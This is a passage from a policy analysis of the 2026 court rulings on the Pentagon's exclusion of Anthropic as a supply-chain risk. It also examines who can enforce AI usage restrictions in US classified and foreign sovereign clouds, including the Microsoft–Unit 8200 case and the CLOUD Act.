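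According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. She concluded the opposite, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

She also objected that, under the majority's reasoning, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable is certain to engage in manipulation, which makes the word "risk" meaningless. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to agree to the secretary's demands or face the same designation.

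The statute's text supports both sides. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier law, which suggests that it wanted wider coverage. It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But if every act of controlling a product counts as manipulation, introducing an unwanted function would count too, and Congress would have had no reason to add "maliciously". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other threats.

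Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every frontier model developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

CCIA notes that the dissent dealt entirely with this definition. Henderson's vote therefore lends no direct support to the finding of retaliation in California.

### Where the two courts disagree

According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition, but that they did not govern its review of the broader law. Both courts accept that Anthropic influences Claude by training new versions. Lin thought this could not justify emergency action, because the department decides when to install a new version and tests it first. The D.C. Circuit treated the department's dependence on Anthropic for new versions as the risk that the broader law covers.

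In discussing the question about the overseas operation, Lin stressed Amodei's assurance that he did not object, while the appeals court stressed the department's uncertainty. Both accounts may be accurate, because the department could have stayed worried even after his assurance.

The two courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because of the contract. They differed partly because Lin reviewed the social media posts, which contained insults and orders to the whole government, while the D.C. Circuit judged only the formal exclusion under section 4713. But that doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Michael's memorandum, which included a complaint about the press, lay behind both designations.

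The contract dispute explains why the department wanted Claude off its systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated civilian work, or why Trump's order covered the housing finance regulator. Lin's finding is convincing for those wider measures. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is at least plausible for the narrower exclusion from defence systems.

The courts also differ on urgency. Lin found no emergency that excused the lack of a hearing, but the majority found that the department had to move quickly. Anthropic had pointed out that the department was demanding to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding contractors to use it. That is a strong argument against the majority, because it would make little sense to keep relying on a supplier that might sabotage a war during the war's first months.

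Both statutes require considering less intrusive measures, in nearly the same words, so their differences cannot explain the different results. Lin found only boilerplate statements that no such measures existed. She noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention the difficulty of controlling subcontractors, which the government raised later. The D.C. Circuit accepted that difficulty as a sufficient reason.

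### The arguments of each side's supporters

Fifteen briefs from outside groups supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the government, though that imbalance is weak evidence of which side was right. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, and Catholic theologians.

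The brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* repeats the government's argument about accountability and adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the related point that the military needs full access to Claude if it builds the model into sensitive systems, in a post that WFMD reproduces.

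These are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, and nobody disputed its right to do so. It is harder to explain why it also needed a national security designation. The law blog Notice & Comment observed that the department had used a rarely invoked statute instead of ordinary procurement channels.

The government's best reply is that even if the department ends its own contract with Anthropic, Claude may still be inside products it buys from other companies. Lin thought ordinary rules could deal with this, and cited one that stops contractors from giving larger subcontracts to debarred companies. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard Claude subscription. To use the rule, the government would also have had to debar Anthropic first, through a process that gives the company more protection. It would have been simpler to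 write a ban on Claude into the defence contracts where it mattered.

Companies that sell to the government worried that they would be affected. In California, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said their members did not know what to do about products built with Claude's help. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they had doubts. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in total in 2026. The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's growth in April and June, but by then Lin had suspended most of the measures.

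Thirty-eight employees of AI companies raised the concern that the measures would discourage the people who best understand the technology from discussing its possible misuse. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may add to that worry, because a developer's openness about its safety training can become part of the case for excluding it. In describing Claude's restrictions, the opinion quotes Amodei's published account of training that gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality".

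### The move away from Claude

The department moved away from Claude without waiting for a final ruling. Lin's injunction had left it free to change suppliers by lawful means, and by Michael's account about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September, two weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the rest had moved by the end of September, as Michael had expected.

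The ruling matters more for contractors and for Anthropic's chances of returning. Bot Mutiny cites a report in *Wired* that the section 4713 designation will stay in place indefinitely and that both cases could face years of appeals.

### The government's interest in Mythos

Officials kept working with Anthropic on another model while the government was fighting the company in court. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would use its Mythos model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. According to news reports that Lin cites, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

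The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model soon after the department had excluded the company as a security risk under section 4713. That exclusion was still in force.

Lin saw this as further evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, and noted that it had offered no explanation. The evidence is strong against the original claim, because a government that expected Anthropic to poison its models would be unlikely to use one to examine critical software. It is weaker against the theory that won in the D.C. Circuit. An agency might trust Mythos to look for software flaws, a task Anthropic wants it to do, and still doubt that Claude would help with a military operation. But that doubt concerns only particular uses, and the department could have excluded Claude from those alone.

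### What could still change

Anthropic argues in its petition that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

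The full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split vote and the breadth of the majority's definition also make a rehearing more likely.

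The California ruling could also be overturned. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Its earlier appeal against the March injunction had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

### What a supplier risks by insisting on a restriction

The California ruling gives some protection to a supplier that states its limits openly. The government can decline to buy, but it may not order a boycott of the company or punish it for arguing in public. Under section 3252, an openly stated restriction is not sabotage.

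The D.C. Circuit's decision makes that protection much less useful in practice. The department can choose section 4713 next time, and only the D.C. Circuit can review the result. Civilian agencies can do the same, because any agency head can use the statute. An agency must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority accepted the inconvenience of a closer inquiry as sufficient support for the second finding.

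A supplier that insists on a restriction can therefore lose both the contract in question and its place in other companies' products for that agency, which was the larger business for Anthropic. Offering to leave on good terms does not prevent this, as Anthropic had made that offer several times.

The ruling may also affect how suppliers design their restrictions. The majority relied largely on evidence of what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse, so a company that wants to avoid the same finding has a reason to train fewer refusals into its government models, or to write limits that forbid only what the law already forbids. Either change would weaken the restrictions the company set out to protect.

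The department could make the same finding about OpenAI, which it chose as one of the replacements, if one of the classifiers that OpenAI says it runs on classified networks blocked a lawful request. Under the September ruling, OpenAI's reasons for blocking the request would not matter.

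## Who can enforce a restriction?

To enforce a restriction, someone has to know that a forbidden use is happening and have the power to stop it. In government clouds, the people who know about a use are often the ones who asked for it. The developer wrote many of the restrictions but usually has the least information and the slowest remedies.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Department of War broke the terms, "as with any contract", but federal contracts give a supplier less freedom to stop work than commercial ones do. A commercial supplier that believes its customer has seriously broken a contract can often stop work and argue later, whereas a federal contractor must first take its claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency it is complaining about. That officer's decision is final unless the contractor appeals, as Trope explains.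 The standard duty to keep working applies during the dispute, so a developer that stopped could itself be in breach.

The developer may be able to avoid this. The standard clause covers claims "arising under" the contract, which may exclude a claim that the government broke it, though agencies can use a broader version. The clause may also not apply at all, because the department often buys prototypes through agreements outside the usual purchasing rules, and its July 2025 awards to the four developers were for prototypes. In that case, the right to stop would depend on the agreement itself, and OpenAI has not published the relevant part of its agreement.

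After a contract ends, an installed model keeps running until somebody with access switches it off. The department may lose its legal right to use the copy, but the files stay on machines that it or its contractors control.

OpenAI may have more leverage because it says it runs classifiers alongside its model. If it stopped running them, the model might stop working or might keep running unchecked, and OpenAI has not explained which. OpenAI could also withdraw its cleared engineers within days, but they may be the only OpenAI staff able to notice a further breach.

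A developer's strongest option is to refuse to supply the next model. If its contract promises access to its best models, as the July 2025 awards do, it may have to wait until the contract expires. The refusal then puts the department at a disadvantage only as the installed model falls behind competing models, which the department can buy instead.

A developer that stops work can also lose future contracts. Trope notes that officials assess a contractor's performance at least once a year and consult those assessments when awarding later contracts. One bad dispute does not necessarily prevent a company from winning more work. The department ended General Dynamics' and McDonnell Douglas's contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, and it usually kept considering bids from companies whose contracts it had ended. Anthropic's exclusion shows that the department can now respond much more harshly.

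### What a court could award

A developer that disagrees with the contracting officer can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Both mainly award money and would not normally order an agency to stop using a model. A copyright claim over the forbidden use would not help much, because federal law also limits that claim against the government to compensation. Anthropic won an injunction in California over how the government had punished it, but it never claimed that the department had broken the usage policy.

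Money damages are a poor remedy when an agency breaks a use restriction. If the agency pays its bill but uses the model to profile Americans, the developer has lost little that a court can measure. The people profiled are harmed, but they are not parties to the contract.

Secrecy can defeat even a claim for money. The A-12 contractors argued that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not settle the point without exposing state secrets, so it granted neither side relief. A court could do the same if a developer accused a classified programme of breaking its terms, and the department would then keep the model.

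### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to the National Security Agency. The case shows that a cloud provider can disable services used by a government customer, though it may first need substantial information from outsiders.

The unit had worked with Microsoft since 2021 to move intelligence material into Azure, according to a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The unit built a system that let officers replay and analyse the mobile phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources told The Guardian that a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands held as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls.

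Microsoft's first investigation found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft (2025) announced this in May 2025, after employees raised concerns about the war in Gaza. Its reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents.

On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets published their investigation of the phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the reviewers had used the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the evidence supported parts of the reporting and included the ministry's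 use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He announced the suspension on 25 September, 50 days after the investigation was published.

Smith credited The Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not reach under its privacy commitments. Microsoft would probably not have acted without those sources, since it could have searched the same business records in May. For the second review, the article identified a particular unit, country and kind of data to look for.

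The suspension may have done little to the surveillance itself. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Israeli officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that operations were not damaged (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). They had reason to play down the loss, but the early transfer makes their account plausible.

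Microsoft kept its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. It finished the inquiry in June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that the company's findings had not changed and that it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and has given employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

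Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may know about a forbidden use but be legally barred from telling the company. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face the same problem in the United States.

### Could a provider do this in a classified cloud?

A supplier would find it much harder to enforce a restriction on a customer's own servers or in a government cloud than in its own commercial cloud. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Azure under a standard commercial relationship, so Microsoft could measure its storage and disable its subscriptions. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the Israeli defense ministry's separate government cloud, which other companies supplied, and its reviews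 covered neither.

An American classified region falls in between. The provider supplies the infrastructure, and where its own cleared employees run it, they could physically switch off a service. The provider presumably also measures use to charge for it, but it would learn less from those measurements about how a language model is used than it did about the recorded calls. Office files could not easily account for 8,000 terabytes of audio, whereas a million two-page profiles of Americans would take up only about six gigabytes of text. To establish a breach, somebody would have to read the prompts, then get the government's permission to discuss them with the provider's executives.

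An American provider would also risk its business with the US government, which buys far more than AI from Microsoft and AWS. Berger warned that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies might avoid relying on them. He suggested that US lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions.

Eight months later, President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It directs security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

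Read strictly, this order would stop Microsoft and AWS from keeping the power to suspend an AI service that troops rely on. It also seems to conflict with the design OpenAI described in February, because a classifier that blocks a request prevents use of the system, and OpenAI claimed "full discretion" over its classifiers. The department may regard the classifiers as an approved part of the system, or OpenAI may have since given up some of that discretion.

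### What the integrator controls

Among the private companies, the integrator often knows most about what an agency does with a model. It builds the software that determines which databases the model can search, which staff can use it and where the answers go. This lets the integrator enforce, with immediate effect, some limits that a model could not apply from a prompt alone. For example, it could block the model's access to purchased location data, or hold back a list of targets until an officer approves it.

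The integrator works for the agency, though. If the agency wants the approval step removed, the integrator can refuse only by pointing to a contract or a law, and it may lose the business if it refuses, so its promise to the developer is weak protection. When an Anthropic official discussed the Maduro raid with a Palantir executive, the executive reportedly told the Pentagon about the conversation.

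The agency can also order the integrator to drop the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a State Department instruction, given after Trump's February order, to "strip them out as a sub" (remove Anthropic as a subcontractor). Trump's June memorandum also extends its contract terminations to subcontractors.

### The rules in force in late 2026

An agency can stop its own use of a model faster than any supplier can. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's February order, and it was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The military took months because its classified work depended on the model. Officials can therefore enforce a restriction on themselves, but they need a rule that requires them to do so.

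Until June 2026, the main rules on national security AI came from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and a framework published with it. The framework prohibited agencies from, for example, using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing human control from a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

That list is almost certainly no longer in force. Trump's memorandum "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" presumably covers it, since the framework existed to carry out the 2024 memorandum. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the policies of February 2026, when the framework still applied, but the contract wording it has published doesn't cite the framework.

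The replacement memorandum is less restrictive. It bars security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance, and agencies may still analyse purchased data where the law allows. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to protect rights. Nobody outside the government can sue to enforce the memorandum, which expressly creates no legal rights.

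Trump set a 3 September deadline for more detailed rules: a policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an update to the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The department does not appear to have published the update by early December, so the 2023 version (*DoDD 3000.09*) probably still applies. It is unclear whether officials completed the other two documents.

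The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the targets are AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That goes beyond the memorandum's text, which does not mention usage policies. But Trump signed the memorandum three months after the break with Anthropic, so suppliers would be wise to assume that the law firm is right. Agencies can waive the rule for up to a year, and Breaking Defense says a waiver could cover the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos.

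The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* asks whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress has authority to decide where lawful use ends. On a classified network, the executive decides first, and the developer, the courts and Congress may never learn what it decided.

### Commanders and inspectors

Trump's memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. They can find out what their staff are doing and order them to stop, though they may have asked for the work themselves. Their lawyers can object, but they will mostly ask whether an operation is legal and may never have seen the developer's contract.

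Inspectors general are more independent. They can read classified records and question staff, but can only recommend changes. The defence secretary can block his department's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, but has to give Congress his reasons. Inspectors general lost some of their independence in January 2025, when Trump removed the defence department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

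Intelligence staff have separate channels for reporting activities that may be illegal or break official policy. The bodies that receive these reports do not exist to enforce a supplier's terms. If an office used purchased data to track Americans in a way that the law allowed but OpenAI's contract forbade, an inspector might reasonably conclude there was nothing to investigate.

### What Congress can see

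Congress has given itself the most information about autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires one review before formal development of such a weapon begins and another before the military fields it. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary can waive either review in cases of urgent military need.

Section 1061 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees. Each report must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare notes that the section also lets Congress see the department's legal analysis. But the duty covers only systems under the directive, and a cloud model that suggests targets to an officer may not count as a weapon.

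Broader provisions in the same law require officials to study AI but do not forbid any use of it. Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track matters such as the safety and fairness of its AI. The Institute for Law & AI describes a new Pentagon committee on advanced AI and a standard method for assessing the models the department uses.

Drafts of the following year's law go further. The Senate's version would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons or applying lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. This ban would protect people whom OpenAI's contract leaves out, such as a foreign student in Ohio, and would apply whichever company supplied the model. The House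 Armed Services Committee's draft, *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents in the department. The two chambers must still negotiate a final text, which could drop or weaken these provisions.

Even with a clear statute, Congress would depend on the department's reports or a whistleblower to learn of violations. Its tools, such as hearings and funding cuts, take months or years to work.

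### The Defense Production Act

The government may also be able to override a developer's refusal to supply its next model. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Three days later, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased Claude out. Trump did not name a law, and neither man carried out his threat.

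The act supports some demands more clearly than others. Ordering Anthropic to deliver an existing model before serving other customers would resemble the orders that manufacturers have long received. Ordering it to drop its contract terms would be more doubtful. If the government ordered it to train a model that refuses less, Anthropic could argue that it was being made to create a product it does not sell, and that the order compelled its speech. No court appears to have decided whether the act authorizes such an order.

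Compulsion would also be awkward in practice, because if the department forced unwilling engineers to build a model, it would have more reason to fear the secret changes it had warned the courts about. Threatening to issue an order may be more useful than issuing one, since wilfully disobeying an order under the act is a crime and few executives would want to risk prosecution to test the act's limits.

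### Which restrictions have an informed enforcer?

| Actor | What it can do | What it must know first | How fast it can act | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | End the contract, withdraw staff or refuse the next model | That the customer broke the terms, usually from a leak or the customer itself | Days to withdraw staff; months or years before a missing model matters | A breach claim, exclusion or a compulsory order |
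| Cloud provider | Suspend a service or account, where its contract still allows this | Enough about the use to show a breach | Quickly once it decides, but Microsoft took 50 days to announce a decision | Its wider government business |
| Integrator | Restrict users, data and actions in its software | How the agency uses the system, which it often knows | Immediately | Losing the agency as a customer |
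| Commander or agency head | Order staff to stop | What staff are doing | The same day, unless operations depend on the model | Losing a useful tool |
| Inspector general | Investigate and recommend changes | A complaint, or a reason to audit | Usually months | A blocked inquiry or dismissal |
| Congress | Demand reports, cut funding or change the law | What the department or a whistleblower reveals | Months to years | Blame for hampering the military |

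Restrictions work best when the agency wants them enforced. No agency wants an employee to use its model to design a virus or spy on a former partner. An agency that keeps logs and reads them can discover such misuse and cut off the employee's access the same day.

Informed reviewers also check compliance with limits on autonomous weapons, and Congress is now notified of waivers. This protection lasts only as long as the directive requires those reviews, and it is weaker for a targeting system that the department does not classify as a weapon.

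A developer's ban on work that the agency wants to do and considers lawful has the weakest enforcement. For example, if an agency uses a model to profile Americans from purchased data, its managers know and the integrator may know, but neither has much reason to stop it. The developer would object, but it probably doesn't know. OpenAI could be an exception if its cleared staff can see the prompts and report them to its executives, and if its classifiers can still block requests after the June order.

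## How does control differ in sovereign clouds outside the United States?

Most governments outside the United States and China that want a frontier model have to buy it from an American company. They worry that the supplier, or the US government acting through the supplier, could read their data or cut off the service. A sovereign cloud is supposed to reduce that risk, but a barrier that blocks the cloud provider's access to the data usually blocks the model developer's access too.

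An American provider can set up a separate region with local staff, let a locally controlled company run its technology, or install equipment on the customer's premises.

### A separate region run by an American company

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with a first region in Brandenburg, Germany. Amazon still owns the business, but *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, reports that the cloud has its own corporate structure under German law and only EU-based operating staff. An AWS representative said in Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck* that those employees may work only while physically in the EU. AWS also says the cloud can keep running if it loses its connection to infrastructure outside the EU, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight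 inside the EU*.

The choice of models on the AWS European Sovereign Cloud is limited. In May 2026 AWS announced that it would add Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, from Mistral and OpenAI. In September it added Google's Gemma 4. *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) described Gemma 4 as the first open-weight family available there, which suggests the Mistral and OpenAI models had not yet arrived. Neither announcement included Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed GPT models, so European agencies that want the best models may have to use a less separate cloud.

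AWS processes Gemma prompts only in Brandenburg, whereas its ordinary service can spread requests across several countries. As on ordinary Bedrock, AWS doesn't store prompts or share them with the model's developer by default, and it says its operators cannot read them. But for certain models, AWS may keep some data to detect abuse. It is unclear who would review that data, or whether an alert based on it could leave the EU.

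Google has very little control over Gemma 4 there because it released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict how people use the software. An agency that uses Gemma 4 for surveillance might break AWS's rules or European law, but not the licence.

### American technology run by a local company

In France, Bleu sells Microsoft's cloud services and S3NS sells Google's. Capgemini and Orange own Bleu, and Thales controls S3NS. Both designed their services to meet SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's standard for sensitive data, and S3NS qualified in December 2025. The standard limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together, so an American parent company cannot simply order the operator to hand over data.

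The operator still depends on American companies for software and AI models. If Microsoft or Google stopped sending updates, the cloud would probably keep running for a while but gradually become less secure. Bleu can offer a GPT model only if Microsoft and OpenAI agree to supply a copy. It is unclear whether Bleu or S3NS offered a closed frontier model by December 2026.

Germany's equivalent is Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Azure technology. In September 2025, SAP (2025) and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, which would give public employees access to OpenAI's models through Delos. OpenAI said the partners planned to launch it in 2026. It is unclear whether civil servants were using it by early December, or which models it would include. In promising sovereignty and data privacy, the partners did not specify whether SAP, Microsoft or OpenAI would run the safety filters, or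 whether OpenAI would learn of suspected misuse.

OpenAI's arrangements with other governments are often much closer to ordinary business contracts. In October 2025 it announced that 2,500 staff at Britain's Ministry of Justice would get ChatGPT Enterprise, and that British customers could choose to store their data in the UK. Even when data is stored there, OpenAI still controls the service and can update its filters or suspend an account.

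### Equipment on the customer's premises

Google goes furthest in cutting its own connection to the customer's cloud. The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud needs no link to Google or the internet and can stay disconnected "in perpetuity", according to a Google datasheet. In April 2026, Google announced new features for bringing Gemini to customers' own sites (Sambi, 2026). Early users of Gemini on the system included three Singapore government bodies, among them the defence ministry's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, SC Media reported. Britain's defence ministry, the German armed forces' IT company and NATO's communications agency all signed contracts for Google's sovereign or air-gapped cloud in 2025, though these contracts do not necessarily include Gemini.

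Google's terms give it some control over its generative models even in the disconnected, air-gapped system. Customers can run much of the other software themselves, but Google offers the models only as part of a system it operates. Customers send requests through an interface and may not download any part of a model. When the contract ends, they must delete the models from every system they can access.

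Google's general rules on prohibited uses, including any later changes, also apply to air-gapped services. Google may suspend a service immediately if it suspects the customer is extracting the model, using it to build a competing product, or offering it to children. It may also withdraw its models if the customer fails to guard them properly. These terms don't give Google the same right to suspend a service immediately for other prohibited uses, such as unlawful surveillance, although the customer's main agreement may.

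Some customers can turn off the safety filters, or have Google do it, and are then "solely responsible" for the output. No automatic alert can leave a disconnected site, so Google would learn of misuse only if somebody at the site noticed it and was allowed to report it. The people operating the service for Google might notice, but if they hold clearances from the customer's government, they could, like Microsoft's cleared staff, be legally barred from telling their employer.

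Microsoft's disconnected option leaves more of the work to the customer. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that organisations could run its Azure Local infrastructure without a cloud connection and bring large AI models into it through Foundry Local, its software for running models on local machines. Channel Dive reports that the large models are for "qualified customers". It is unclear whether these models include OpenAI's closed models. With an open-weight model, the customer could probably replace the filters and keep the model running whatever Microsoft did.

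On 2 December 2026 AWS began offering Claude in customers' own data centres through its AI Factories. Under the arrangement described in Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the equipment. Several agencies in a national AI programme can share one installation. OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

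An AWS AI Factory is on the customer's premises but is not air-gapped. It connects to the customer's other AWS services, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claude on-premises* that neither AWS nor Anthropic has described a way to run it offline. The customer and AWS agree on what nationality and clearance the operating staff must have. AWS says that its hardware prevents those staff from reading prompts, and that Anthropic has no access to the prompts either. Cornelißen found no independent check of this protection.

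Customers can choose among Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, while the more powerful Fable is available only in some places, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026). Offering Fable at all is surprising, because Anthropic said in June that it needed to see customers' prompts to Fable 5 to catch new attacks. A scheme it introduced in September, developed with large banks, may meet that need in another way. The scheme can keep the data used to detect misuse in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. It is unclear whether AI Factories use this scheme.

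| Arrangement | Models | Where inference happens | Who runs the filters | Can abuse alerts leave? | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Gemma 4; Nova 2 Lite and open models from Mistral and OpenAI announced | Brandenburg, for Gemma 4 | AWS | Unclear | AWS's European company, perhaps on its parent's orders |
| Bleu and S3NS | No closed frontier model confirmed | France | Unclear | Unclear | The French operator; Microsoft or Google can withhold updates |
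| Delos | OpenAI models planned for 2026 | Germany | Unclear | Unclear | Delos; Microsoft or OpenAI can withhold updates and models |
| Google air-gapped | Gemini | The customer's site | Google, though some customers can disable them | Only if a person passes them on | Google, on the grounds in its contract |
| Microsoft disconnected | Large models, not identified | The customer's site | Probably the customer | Only if a person passes them on | The customer; Microsoft's contractual rights are unclear |
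| AWS AI Factory | Claude; OpenAI models coming | The customer's site | Probably AWS | Unclear, but Anthropic cannot see prompts | AWS |

### Can American authorities reach the data?

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. Investigators ordinarily need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of messages, and the provider can challenge that warrant. Intelligence agencies have separate powers under different rules.

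Storing data in Europe therefore does not by itself prevent American authorities from obtaining it. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He answered under oath that he could not, but said it had never happened. AWS has likewise said that, since it began counting such disclosures in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

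Whether a provider has "control" of the data depends on the design. A French company with no American parent, rather than Microsoft, holds the data in Bleu's cloud. With AWS's European cloud, a court might have to decide whether the American parent controls data held by its German subsidiary. AWS could argue that it cannot hand over data its staff have no technical means of reading. Cornelißen notes that AWS and Anthropic did not address this question when they announced Claude for AI Factories.

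With language models, the data a foreign investigator can obtain depends heavily on what the system stores. A provider can't hand over a prompt that it deleted as soon as the model answered. But agencies often keep chat histories and uploaded files, and Anthropic recommends that Bedrock customers log their activity for at least 30 days so that they can investigate misuse. A foreign investigator could request those logs too. If only the agency holds the encryption keys, the provider may be able to hand over the files only in encrypted form.

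### The International Criminal Court's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

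Many European politicians took this as proof that Washington could switch off a public institution's software. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

Both versions can be true, because Khan could have lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. Microsoft's wording leaves open who disabled it. For a government worried about its own access, who disabled the account matters less than the reason, which was an American order against one person. He could be disconnected even if neither Microsoft nor the court had a dispute with him. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

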